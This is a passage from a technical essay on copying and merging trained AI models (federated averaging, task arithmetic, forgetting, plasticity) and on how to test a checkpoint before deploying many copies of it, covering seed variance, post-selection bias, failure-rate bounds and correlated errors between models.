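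The copies lose nothing by working separately, and they are identical again before the next step. Engineers have long trained large networks this way because many machines can process more data than one. Hinton's claim is literally true of such training. But these copies are all part of one training run spread over many machines, and none of them has a history of its own.

Averaging after every step also requires sending a lot of data. At 2 bytes per weight, a trillion weights are 16 trillion bits, which would take about 27 minutes to send once at 10 gigabits per second. Machines in a data center have much faster connections, but robots in people's homes would have to average less often, and their weights would diverge in between.

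### Robots that shared their practice

Google's robots of 2016 were an early case of pooling experience. In the trial-and-error experiments that Google Research described, the robots sent records of their actions and the outcomes to a central server. The server used all the records to improve one network, without averaging weights, and each robot regularly took a fresh copy of that network.

Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, came closer to Hinton's scheme. Four robot arms each practiced opening their own door. Each robot's computer stored the robot's attempts, used them to calculate changes to a shared policy, and sent only those changes to the server. This took much less communication than sending the camera images.

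After training, each robot made 50 attempts on a door whose handle none of them had practiced with, and all four could open it in most positions. When the experimenters moved one robot's camera by 4 or 5 centimeters, it still succeeded about half the time. A policy trained with one robot and one door failed both tests. However, the shared policy had learned from several doors as well as several robots. One robot that practiced on all the doors might have done as well, although it would have taken longer.

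In simulations with up to eight robots, pooling their experience greatly reduced the training time. The policy learned slightly less from each attempt, because the robots and the server often worked with versions that were a little out of date. The method also assumes that the robots are physically similar. Yahya and colleagues suggest that robots with different bodies could share one part of a policy, such as what they have learned about images, while each keeps a separate part for controlling its own motors.

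### Averaging less often

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train a network on people's phones without collecting their photos and messages. Their method, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current network to a random group of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy for a while on its own data.
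3. The phones send back their new weights, and the server averages them, with more weight for phones that have more data.

They simulated the phones and counted the rounds needed to reach a set accuracy. One network had to recognize handwritten digits, and another had to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays.

| Data on each phone | Rounds with one step between averages | Rounds with many steps between averages |
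|---|---|---|
| Random mix of digits | 626 | 18 |
| Mostly just two digits | 483 | 173 |
| Random lines of Shakespeare | 2,488 | 192 |
| Lines of a single role | 3,906 | 41 |

Training the copies for longer between rounds of averaging greatly reduced the number of rounds needed, even when the phones had very different data. It helped least when most phones had examples of only two digits, and some shorter periods of training then took up to twice as many rounds as averaging after every step. In a larger test with posts by more than 500,000 authors on a social network, federated averaging took 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds with averaging after every step.

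The Shakespeare network stopped improving or got worse when its copies trained separately for very long periods. McMahan and colleagues suggest shortening these periods as training goes on. So Hinton's claim also holds for copies that train separately for a while, provided that they start each round from the same weights and are averaged often enough.

### Merging after a long separation

Copies that work for different owners for a year would meet only once, at the end. Suppose a network has two weights, both 0. One copy learns French by raising the first weight to 1, and the other learns chess by raising the second to 1. Their weights are now (1, 0) and (0, 1). An engineer can average them or add their changes to the original:

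average = (0.5, 0.5)

sum = (1, 1)

If two copies have each changed a different weight, averaging their weights keeps only half of each change, while adding both changes to the original weights keeps them in full. With a thousand such copies, averaging would keep only a thousandth of each change.

Federated averaging solves this problem by repeating the training and the averaging. If both copies start again from (0.5, 0.5) and complete their own lessons, they reach (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which average to (0.75, 0.75). After ten rounds, they have 99.9 percent of both lessons. A thousand copies would need about 2,300 rounds to reach 90 percent. Copies that are merged only once, after a long separation, have no later rounds in which to recover what averaging removes.

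Adding the changes can go wrong too. If both copies learned French and have the weights (1, 0), their average is correct, but the sum is (2, 0), which is twice as far as either lesson required. Engineers therefore often use a formula with an adjustable factor, λ:

merged weights = original weights + λ × (sum of the changes)

With n copies, λ = 1/n gives the average and λ = 1 gives the full sum. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced this approach as task arithmetic. In its experiments, adding the changes from several fine-tuned models produced one model that was good at all their tasks, and sometimes better than the models fine-tuned for a single task.

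*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged fine-tuned versions of language models from four families, using twelve versions of each base model, and tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks. Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably produced a model better than the base and all twelve versions. More elaborate methods, some designed to prevent conflicts between the versions' changes, brought no gains and lowered performance when poorly tuned.

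*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, is more favorable to methods that take conflicts into account. It reports that merged models keep most of their sources' abilities most consistently when engineers use these methods, the models are similar in size and the tasks are related. The findings may differ partly because the standards do, since keeping most of each model's ability is easier than outperforming all of them. The 2025 experimenters also merged whatever versions were available, even if their tasks were unrelated.

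Real lessons, unlike French and chess in the example, often change the same weights in different directions. Researchers call this interference. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much a merge will disturb the base model:

disturbance is proportional to λ × √interference

Halving λ halves the disturbance, but also the change that each lesson contributes. The researchers used this estimate to predict whether each of fourteen further merges would leave the model performing well below its base, and were right about twelve. Fourteen merges are a small sample, but a developer could use such a prediction to rule out a bad merge before spending time on it.

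### When the average is worse than either copy

Averaging can also destroy a skill that both copies have. Suppose a network has a single weight and the loss is

loss = (w² − 1)²

One copy has learned w = 1 and the other w = −1. Both solve the task with a loss of 0, but in different ways. Averaging them gives w = 0, which has a loss of 1 and does not solve the task. Researchers call this rise in the loss on the straight line between two networks a loss barrier.

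Whether the copies end up on opposite sides depends on when they separated. The slope of this loss is 4w(w² − 1). At w = 0 the slope is zero, so a tiny disturbance decides whether training leads to 1 or to −1. At w = 0.5 the slope is −1.5, so training raises w toward 1. Two copies that separate at 0.5 will both end up near 1, and so will their average.

Large networks behave similarly. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues made two copies of image-classifying networks at various points in training. They finished training both copies on the same pictures in different random orders, then measured the errors of networks on the line between the two. When they made the copies before training began, networks on this line did no better than guessing in all but the smallest case. For two networks that classified small pictures, the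 rise in error along the line disappeared when they made the copies 1.5 and 3 percent of the way through training. For two networks that classified larger photographs, they had to wait until 16 and 20 percent.

A fully trained model is well past this point when a developer copies it, which favours pooling. But Frankle and colleagues trained their copies on the same pictures, while copies that work for different owners would learn from different data. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 600 digits. Averaging them produced a better network than either if both had started from the same random weights, but a very bad one if they had not. Small networks with similar tasks are an easy case, though, and the interference in merged language models shows that a shared start does not guarantee a good merge.

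Engineers can sometimes remove a barrier. In the toy example, flipping the sign of the second copy's weight leaves its loss unchanged and makes the two copies identical. Similarly, two networks may have the same units in a different order. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) examines how reordering the units of one network can reduce the barrier between separately trained networks. Copies of one developed system rarely need reordering, because their units begin in the same order.

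### Forgetting earlier lessons

Even a copy that never merges with others may lose what it knew when it learns something new. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has weights a and b, its old task requires a + b = 2, and training has led to a = 2 and b = 0. A new task requires b = 1. Training on the new task alone raises b to 1 and leaves a at 2, so the sum is now 3 and the network fails at the old task. Setting both weights to 1 would have satisfied both tasks, but nothing in the new data caused training to lower a.

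*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found forgetting in language models. In models with 1 to 7 billion weights, repeated fine-tuning weakened knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the larger models in this range lost more. Training on a series of new tasks also weakened instruction following and safety, much as mathematics training had weakened refusals in the experiments by Maini and colleagues. But another study found that part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge and had only lost the tendency to apply it to the task. Freezing the lowest layers during training largely prevented this loss.

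The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing some old examples with the new ones. In the example above, training on both tasks leads to a = 1 and b = 1. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small share of old text and a temporary increase in the learning rate allowed models with up to 10 billion weights to learn from new text with almost no decline in performance on the old.

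Another remedy is to train a model on its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, rather than on text from elsewhere. Hou and colleagues report that this causes noticeably less forgetting because the model's behavior stays closer to what it was. *TFGN* (2026) proposes a change to the network that requires no old data. It reports almost no forgetting in a model with 8 billion weights after three training phases of a billion tokens each. However, the result comes from the method's developers, and a deployed system might go through many more than three training phases.

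Methods designed for continual learning can already be useful in narrower systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested them on data from the German manufacturer Bosch, which introduced 25 product configurations over five years and could not keep all the sensor data. The methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

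### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that it becomes worse at learning anything new. Unlike forgetting, this can be a problem even if nobody needs the old skills any more.

Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this with a long series of small tasks, all about equally difficult. In each task, the networks had to distinguish a new pair of picture types, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, they classified up to 88 percent of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they learned little or no better than a simple linear network.

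In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on pictures, adding five categories at a time, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. Its earlier training helped at first, but it fell behind after 40 categories, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

A network can lose plasticity even when its task stays the same. A simulated ant-shaped robot learning to walk on a floor with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed on every attempt. When a machine learns by acting, its data change as its behavior changes, so its network has to keep adapting even in an unchanging world.

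Most of the ant's units had become dormant. Many networks use units that output zero when the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If a unit's weights change so that this sum is negative for every input, the slope for those weights is zero, so ordinary training can't revive the unit. Dohare and colleagues therefore reset a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step, a method they call continual backpropagation. This method maintained plasticity apparently indefinitely in the picture tasks and largely maintained it for the ant.

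They conclude that sustained learning requires a random component of this kind. Randomness is a good remedy, but it may not be the only one, because in their own results a penalty that keeps weights small let the network go on improving for at least 5,000 picture tasks without added randomness. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also reports that networks without the usual nonlinear functions do not lose plasticity, and proposes a design that keeps some of this advantage while still learning complex patterns.

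Such a handicap can appear after a single extra round of training. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a set of pictures and then on the whole set, a procedure called a warm start. They compared these networks with others that started from random weights and trained on the whole set. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network on pictures it had not seen.

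| Pictures | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Ten categories of objects and animals | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| One hundred categories | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Warm-started networks learned the training pictures as well as networks trained from scratch, so the warm start harmed only their ability to generalize. Even a few passes through the first half of the pictures did some damage. Ash and Adams found training settings that closed the gap in generalization, but networks trained with these settings took about as long to train as those started from scratch and seemed to have lost what they had learned in the first round.

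Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, is to begin the second round with

new weight = λ × old weight + a small random number

where λ is between 0 and 1. Without the random number, λ = 1 is an ordinary warm start, and a λ close to 0 is almost a fresh start. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but mostly leaves its preferred answers unchanged, so it keeps much of what it learned and can still adjust. With this method, networks learned faster than from a fresh start and generalized about as well.

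Despite these results, starting from a trained model can still make sense. Ash and Adams stress that they studied cases with plenty of data for the new task, and that pretraining still helps when there is little. A copied model can therefore be a good start for a new job even if it is a worse start for decades of further education. The evidence comes from fairly small networks, because repeating such experiments with large language models would cost far too much. When a copy becomes a poor learner, a developer who has kept the original checkpoint can also go back to it and teach a new copy from there, which no human teacher can do with a student.

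### Learning outside the weights

A system can also learn without changing its weights, as GPT-6 Astra did with its notes on unfamiliar games. Hou and colleagues describe memory systems that keep information from one conversation to the next, and libraries where a model stores procedures it has worked out so it can reuse them. They see this as part of a shift from training only the model to improving the whole system around it.

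Learning through notes avoids several of the problems with changing weights. Adding a note about one customer does not overwrite what the model knows about another. An engineer can give the whole note to a thousand copies without averaging anything. Someone can also read, correct or delete the note, whereas a lesson in the weights is usually spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes. Deleting the note removes the lesson completely only if nobody has trained a model on it.

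Copies with identical, frozen weights can still diverge in what they have learned if they keep separate notes. After a year, one may follow a bad procedure that the other never wrote down. Pooling the notes can spread the mistake to every copy. Two notes may also contradict each other, for instance because two offices have different rules, and the system then needs a way to determine which one applies.

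Notes are a limited form of learning because the system has to find the right one at the right time, and the model must already be able to understand and use it. A robot can use a note to find a family's plates, but it is hard to write down how to adjust a grip within a fraction of a second. Some systems therefore change their weights, or a smaller writable state, while they are in use. Hou and colleagues call this test-time training. A longer search for one answer is not learning in this sense, because it leaves the system unchanged.

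Experts disagree about how hard it will be to build models that keep learning after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By August of that year, Hou and colleagues could list many methods that work at some stage of a model's life, but still described large gaps in research on systems that improve themselves. Memory files may be enough for an assistant to remember its users, but not for a machine to acquire a new skill through months of practice.

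## How can one tell that a system is good enough to copy?

Before starting thousands of instances from one checkpoint, a developer has to decide whether it is ready. In Turing's account, a machine's behavior was satisfactory when the teacher judged it so or when it met some other criterion. Applying a criterion is difficult because networks from the same training recipe can get equal scores on a test and still behave differently in use. The best score among several networks is also usually due in part to luck.

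### Setting the standard in advance

Developers who decide which tasks matter only after training will be tempted to choose those the system does well. They can avoid this by writing down the standard before they see the results. For a household robot, the standard might list the tasks, such as clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, and set a maximum failure rate for each kind of mistake. Dropping one plate in 500 may be acceptable, but leaving a stove on would have to be far rarer.

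The failure rate determines how much testing the developer needs. If a system fails at a task with probability p, the probability that it gets through n tasks without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. A hundred flawless tasks are therefore good evidence only against failure rates above about 3 percent. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 flawless tasks. Even that rate may be too high for a system with many copies, since a thousand copies that each do a hundred tasks a day would together fail about a hundred times a day.

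The standard also has to specify whether it measures present skill or the ability to learn. Present skill is enough if the developer will freeze the copies and give them only tasks like those in the test. If each copy has to adapt to a different home, the developer also needs to know how fast the system learns.

### Equal on the test, different in use

Developers usually test a network on data they held back from training but collected in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do about equally well on such a test. The test then gives no reason to prefer one of these networks, even though they may behave very differently on other data.

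One of their simplest examples is a model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β measures how easily the disease spreads and D is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 a day. It is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But if nothing interrupts the epidemic, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and less than 5 percent in the second. A program that fits the model to the early data may settle on either, depending on where its search starts.

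D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 networks to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, changing only the random seed from one to the next. They then tested the networks on strongly distorted versions of the photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in varied settings.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks, in percentage points |
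|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' scores differed more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on distorted ones, so a developer who picked the network with the best ordinary score would not have picked the one that handled pixelation best.

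Starting from the same trained network did not remove the variation. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger pretrained network 30 times from one checkpoint. The resulting networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model are therefore not interchangeable, even if the developer used the same data for both.

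A similar pattern appeared in ten networks for detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes, which differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera they had not been trained on than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not explain all of the extra variation.

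The differences can also concern fairness. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the usual test. For each model, they then measured the correlation between how strongly it associated various professions with women and the percentage of workers in those professions who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others.

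D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for required behavior. They use the word "contract" for a statement of how a system should behave, and "stress test" for an evaluation that could show a breach. A stress test can compare results for different groups of people, or use data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from a new camera. Testers can also change a detail that should not matter, such as replacing "he" with "she", and check whether the answer changes. A developer who includes these requirements in the standard can reject a network that does well only on the usual test.

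### Language models trained more than once

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model repeatedly just to see how much the results vary. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did so with small models. They examined ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly consistent between runs of the same size, but the models often gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with

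κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and found a κ of about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5 percent. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers in accuracy, and only these two had sudden jumps in the loss during training.

Larger models may become more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models first became more similar and then diverged. Late in training, the larger ones slowly converged again, while the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones.

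Even a large model can turn out differently each time it is fine-tuned. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. All three resulting models reasoned in Greek throughout, but the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. The seed made a bigger difference than any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. They estimated that they would need about 11 runs of each version to detect their largest effect, which was 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 runs to detect one of 3.2 points.

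Averages over many tasks are often steadier than individual results. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests training models on an artificial language before real text. Without this preparation, three models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the preparation raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points each time. Its effect on the grammar test BLiMP varied more, from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that in many setups with much smaller models, the same preparation helped in some runs and hurt in others.

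Seeds probably matter even more when a machine learns by acting, because its early actions determine which data it gets. A good result from one training run may not apply to another run of the same recipe, so a developer should test the exact network that will be copied.

### The best of twenty

If training runs give different results, one can train several networks and copy the best, much as Turing proposed trying one child machine after another. But the best is hard to identify, because test scores vary by chance even when the networks are equally good.

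Suppose a developer trains 20 networks that would each succeed at 80 percent of all tasks of some kind, and tests each on 100 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically is from the true rate, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The highest of 20 scores is on average nearly 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, so the best network will appear to succeed about 87 percent of the time. If the developer tests it on 100 new tasks, its expected score is 80 percent again.

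When many networks are tested, one may pass by luck even if the developer fixed the standard in advance. Suppose the standard is 85 percent. One network with a true rate of 80 percent has about a 13 percent chance of reaching it by luck, but the chance that at least one of 20 such networks does so is about 94 percent. Larger tests reduce the problem. With 1,000 tasks each, the best of the 20 would score only about 82 percent. These figures assume the networks' results are independent. If the networks tend to fail at the same tasks, their scores rise and fall together, and the best one stands out less.

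Choosing the highest-scoring network helps when the networks really differ. Suppose their true success rates also have a standard deviation of 4 points around 80 percent. On average, the highest-scoring of 20 networks will then score about 91 percent and have a true rate of about 85 percent, so half of its apparent lead is luck. Testing it on new tasks shows roughly how much of the lead was real, if the developer uses those tasks only once. A developer who rejects that network and tries the next one on the same tasks is selecting again, and will eventually find a network that passes by luck.

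### Weng's criticism of post-selection

Juyang Weng, whose group built the robot SAIL, has made selection of this kind the center of a broad attack on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In *Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading* (2022), he describes a procedure he calls post-selection, in which researchers train many networks, choose the one with the lowest error, and report only that error. He distinguishes three kinds of luck that can make a network look good: how the researchers divided their data, which random weights they started from, and which settings they chose for things such as the learning rate. The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten settings, three values for each, and 20 seeds for every combination, there are

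3¹⁰ × 20 = 1,180,980

networks to choose from.

Weng accuses researchers of two kinds of misconduct: hiding the results of the worse networks, and presenting a score as a test result when they used the same data to choose the network. *On "Deep Learning" Misconduct* (2022) argues that choosing a network is part of training, so a project that uses its test data to choose a network has no separate data left to test it on. This argument is sound, and it applies even if none of the networks trained on the test data.

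To show how misleading selection can be, Weng describes a program that memorizes its training examples and guesses the answer to anything too different from them. The researcher runs it with one seed after another until every guess is right. With ten questions that have two possible answers each, the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 1,024 per seed, so a researcher who tries 5,000 seeds will almost certainly succeed. The winning program will still get only about five of ten new questions right. This proves that a perfect score can be worthless if the number of attempts is unlimited, but not that real networks got their scores this way, because guessing the answers to a thousand such questions would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts.

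Weng alleges that nearly all deep learning publications involve such misconduct, but his 2022 paper does not cover the evidence about particular projects. The charge is also too broad, because choosing a network with one set of data and then testing it on another is a legitimate way to find out how good that network is.

Weng (2024) goes further in *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning*. He concludes in his Lost Luck theorem that the luckiest network has the same expected error on a future test as any of the others, and that the best estimate of that error is the average error of all the trained networks. His proof starts from the fact that the average is the best single guess at a number drawn at random from a group. That is the right estimate for a network if one knows nothing else about it, but the selector also knows the chosen network's own score.

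Weng's conclusion is correct if the networks are all equally good, as in the first version of the example with 20 networks, but not if their true success rates differ. The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues show that networks trained with the same recipe can differ greatly. Weng allows an exception when more is known about a network, such as evidence that it has learned abstract rules, but an ordinary test score can also be informative.

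Weng compares post-selection to showing off a winning lottery ticket as proof of a good method for picking numbers. The comparison fits claims about a training method. If a paper reports 87 percent but its method usually produces networks that reach 80, readers who use the method will be disappointed. Weng proposes reporting the average error of all the networks, along with the lowest, the highest and the three quartiles. Readers would then know what to expect from a new run.

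Copying a network preserves whatever is in its weights. If a lucky seed made the network good at handling pixelated pictures, every copy will have that advantage, but any advantage from easy test questions is lost. Someone who copies the chosen network therefore needs to test it on new data, and could ignore the 19 that the developer discarded. Weng himself says that researchers should evaluate the luckiest network on separate data. The average across all 20 matters again when the developer has to train a replacement.

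He himself avoids the choice by training a single network. His Developmental Networks learn continuously, and he counts every error they make from the start of their "life". He says that under certain conditions different starting weights lead to the same or almost the same network, so there would be nothing to select. He expects the remaining differences between runs to be negligible. Independent experiments would have to confirm this, and even a single network must be tested before anyone copies it.

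Lifetime error is a reasonable measure for a robot that has to work while it learns, since its early mistakes have consequences. It is less useful for judging a checkpoint. Suppose a network makes 300 mistakes in its first 1,000 tasks and 10 in the next 1,000. Its lifetime error rate is 15.5 percent, but a copy made at the end would start with an error rate of about 1 percent. Weng is more convincing when he asks researchers to state what resources they used. He thinks a fair comparison must account for the system's body, the restrictions on how it learns, its training experience and its computing resources.

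### Testing the ability to learn

A low error rate shows what a system can do now, but two systems with the same error rate may learn at very different speeds. Suppose two robots each clear a table successfully 95 percent of the time, but one learns to load a new dishwasher in 10 attempts and the other needs 1,000. Kim's altered checkpoint is a real example, since its outputs barely changed but it did worse after further training. A high score on a known task may also reflect engineers' work rather than the system's learning, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 played a game with a special harness.

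Dupoux and colleagues argue that tests of particular tasks become less informative as systems become more general. They propose two kinds of test for machines that direct their own learning. Unit tests examine one part of the learning system at a time:

- For learning by observation, how few examples the system needs to recognize something new.
- For learning by action, how few attempts it needs to adapt to a new task when rewards are rare.
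- For the part that controls learning, how efficiently it switches between the two when the environment changes.

Integration tests examine the whole system in realistic conditions and compare it with people. Such a test could count the attempts a system needs to learn a new video game, or the hours of exposure it needs to acquire a language as well as a child does. A system could pass all the unit tests and still fail an integration test, for instance because it observes well and acts well but explores at the wrong times. The unit tests would help engineers find the cause. Dupoux and colleagues propose these tests but report no results from them.

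Before copying a checkpoint, a developer might test it on 20 games that were not used in training. The developer would decide beforehand what counts as learning a game, how many attempts and how much computing the system may use, and whether it may keep notes. The share of games it learns within these limits is a better summary than the average number of attempts, because one very hard game can dominate an average. Testing on each game can start from the same checkpoint, so that learning one game does not affect the result for the next.

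If the copies are meant to keep learning for years, the developer should also let one instance learn the games in sequence without resetting it. If later games take fewer attempts than earlier ones of similar difficulty, its learning has something like the snowball effect Turing hoped for. If they take more, it may be losing plasticity. Repeating some of the original tasks at the end would show what it has forgotten.

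As in tests of skill, selection can inflate the result. If the developer uses the 20 games to choose the fastest learner among several checkpoints, those games will probably overstate how fast the chosen checkpoint learns, and the developer will need new games to confirm its speed.

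## Do tests of the original hold for its copies?

Test results for a checkpoint also hold for every instance started from it if the instances keep the same learned state, run in the same surrounding software, get similar inputs and do not go on learning. A developer could even divide 3,000 test tasks among thirty such copies and learn as much about all of them as by giving every task to one. By contrast, one person's driving test is hardly any evidence about how her sister drives.

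### When a condition fails

A copy's learned state may differ slightly from the original's, for example because the developer stores its weights with fewer bits. Suppose the developer gives both versions the same tasks, and that one succeeds where the other fails on a share d of them. Then

copy's failure rate ≤ original's failure rate + d

If the original fails at 0.1 percent of tasks and the copy behaves differently on 1 percent, the copy may fail at up to 1.1 percent, eleven times the original's rate. It may also do better than the original. But 99 percent agreement is too low to show that the copy, like the original, fails at only one task in a thousand.

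A test of a language model is also a test of the instructions, tools and filters around it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists changes to these that can alter a system's risks, such as connecting it to external tools or resetting a safety threshold. (Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.) In one of the paper's examples, a retailer uses a program to rank job applicants, and its personnel department uses the vendor's controls to adjust the scoring and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people now get interviews, so error rates measured with the old settings may no longer apply.

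Changes in the inputs matter because an overall failure rate is an average over different kinds of input. Suppose a household robot fails at 0.05 percent of tasks in kitchens with electric stoves and at 2 percent in kitchens with gas. If 1 percent of the test tasks involved gas, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.07%

In a city where half the kitchens have gas, identical copies would fail at about 1 percent of tasks, or 15 times as often. A developer who had tested enough kitchens of both kinds could have predicted this without new tests. The developer could not calculate the failure rate for a kind of kitchen that was missing from the test.

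A system's inputs can also change while it stays in the same place with the same users. Schnurr imagines a hospital with AI systems from several vendors. One system scores each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses a more sensitive alarm for those with high scores. The first system's vendor then retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. A "high" score now means something slightly different, and the alarm system may receive scores outside the range its vendor tested. The alarm system may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

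If a copy keeps learning, a test of the original describes an earlier version of the copy. Even harmless training can affect whether the test still holds, as the mathematics training did in the experiments by Maini and colleagues.

### A million tasks a day

Suppose all four conditions hold and the original completed 3,000 independent trials without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent. If the copies together do a million tasks a day, they could fail up to about 1,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To lower this limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take one robot 57 years or a thousand copies three weeks.

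The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the robot did its 3,000 tasks in only thirty kitchens, and whether it fails depends entirely on the kitchen, the developer has in effect run thirty trials. The developer can then conclude only that the robot fails in at most about 9.5 percent of kitchens.

An average also does not show whether failures come one at a time or all at once. Suppose every copy relies on the same online map, and an error in the map makes all their tasks fail on one day in a thousand. The average is still 1,000 failures a day, but there are none for years and then a million in one day. A week of testing would miss the problem more than 99 percent of the time, however many trials the developer ran.

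### Asking several copies

People often guard against mistakes by getting a second or third opinion. Suppose that three systems each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. Three copies that make identical errors are always right or wrong together, so their majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the two extra opinions are worthless.

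Copies of a language model usually make some random choices, so a majority vote among them can help a little. Voting makes occasional mistakes rarer but habitual ones more common. If the model gets a particular question wrong on 10 percent of attempts, the majority of three copies will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If it gets the question wrong on 60 percent of attempts, the majority will be wrong 64.8 percent of the time.

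*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of shared failure that takes this randomness into account. Each model answers the same question several times, and the researchers compare every answer from one model with every answer from the other. The measure is

pairs with the same wrong answer / pairs with at least one wrong answer

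Suppose a model answers a question five times, giving the same wrong answer three times and the right one twice, and its copy does the same. Pairing each of the model's answers with each of the copy's gives 25 pairs. Both answers are right in 4 of them, and 9 of the remaining 21 share the wrong answer, so the measure is 9/21, or 43 percent. Two systems with identical weights can therefore score well below 100 percent on a difficult question.

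Models from different companies also make overlapping errors, so a developer who consults several of them may still not get independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models agree when both are wrong. On one collection of tests, two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87 percent, although neither company had publicly stated a direct relationship between the models. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

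When they were wrong, more accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, which is a problem for anyone who wants a panel of good models. Some of this agreement may be harmless. If a test's answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. If 15 models made their errors independently and were each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right on more than 99 percent of yes-or-no questions.

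The paper attributes the vote's poor result to the shared errors. They are probably the main reason, but weak models can outvote a strong one even when their errors differ. The comparison also slightly favors the best single model, because the highest of 15 scores is usually due partly to luck.

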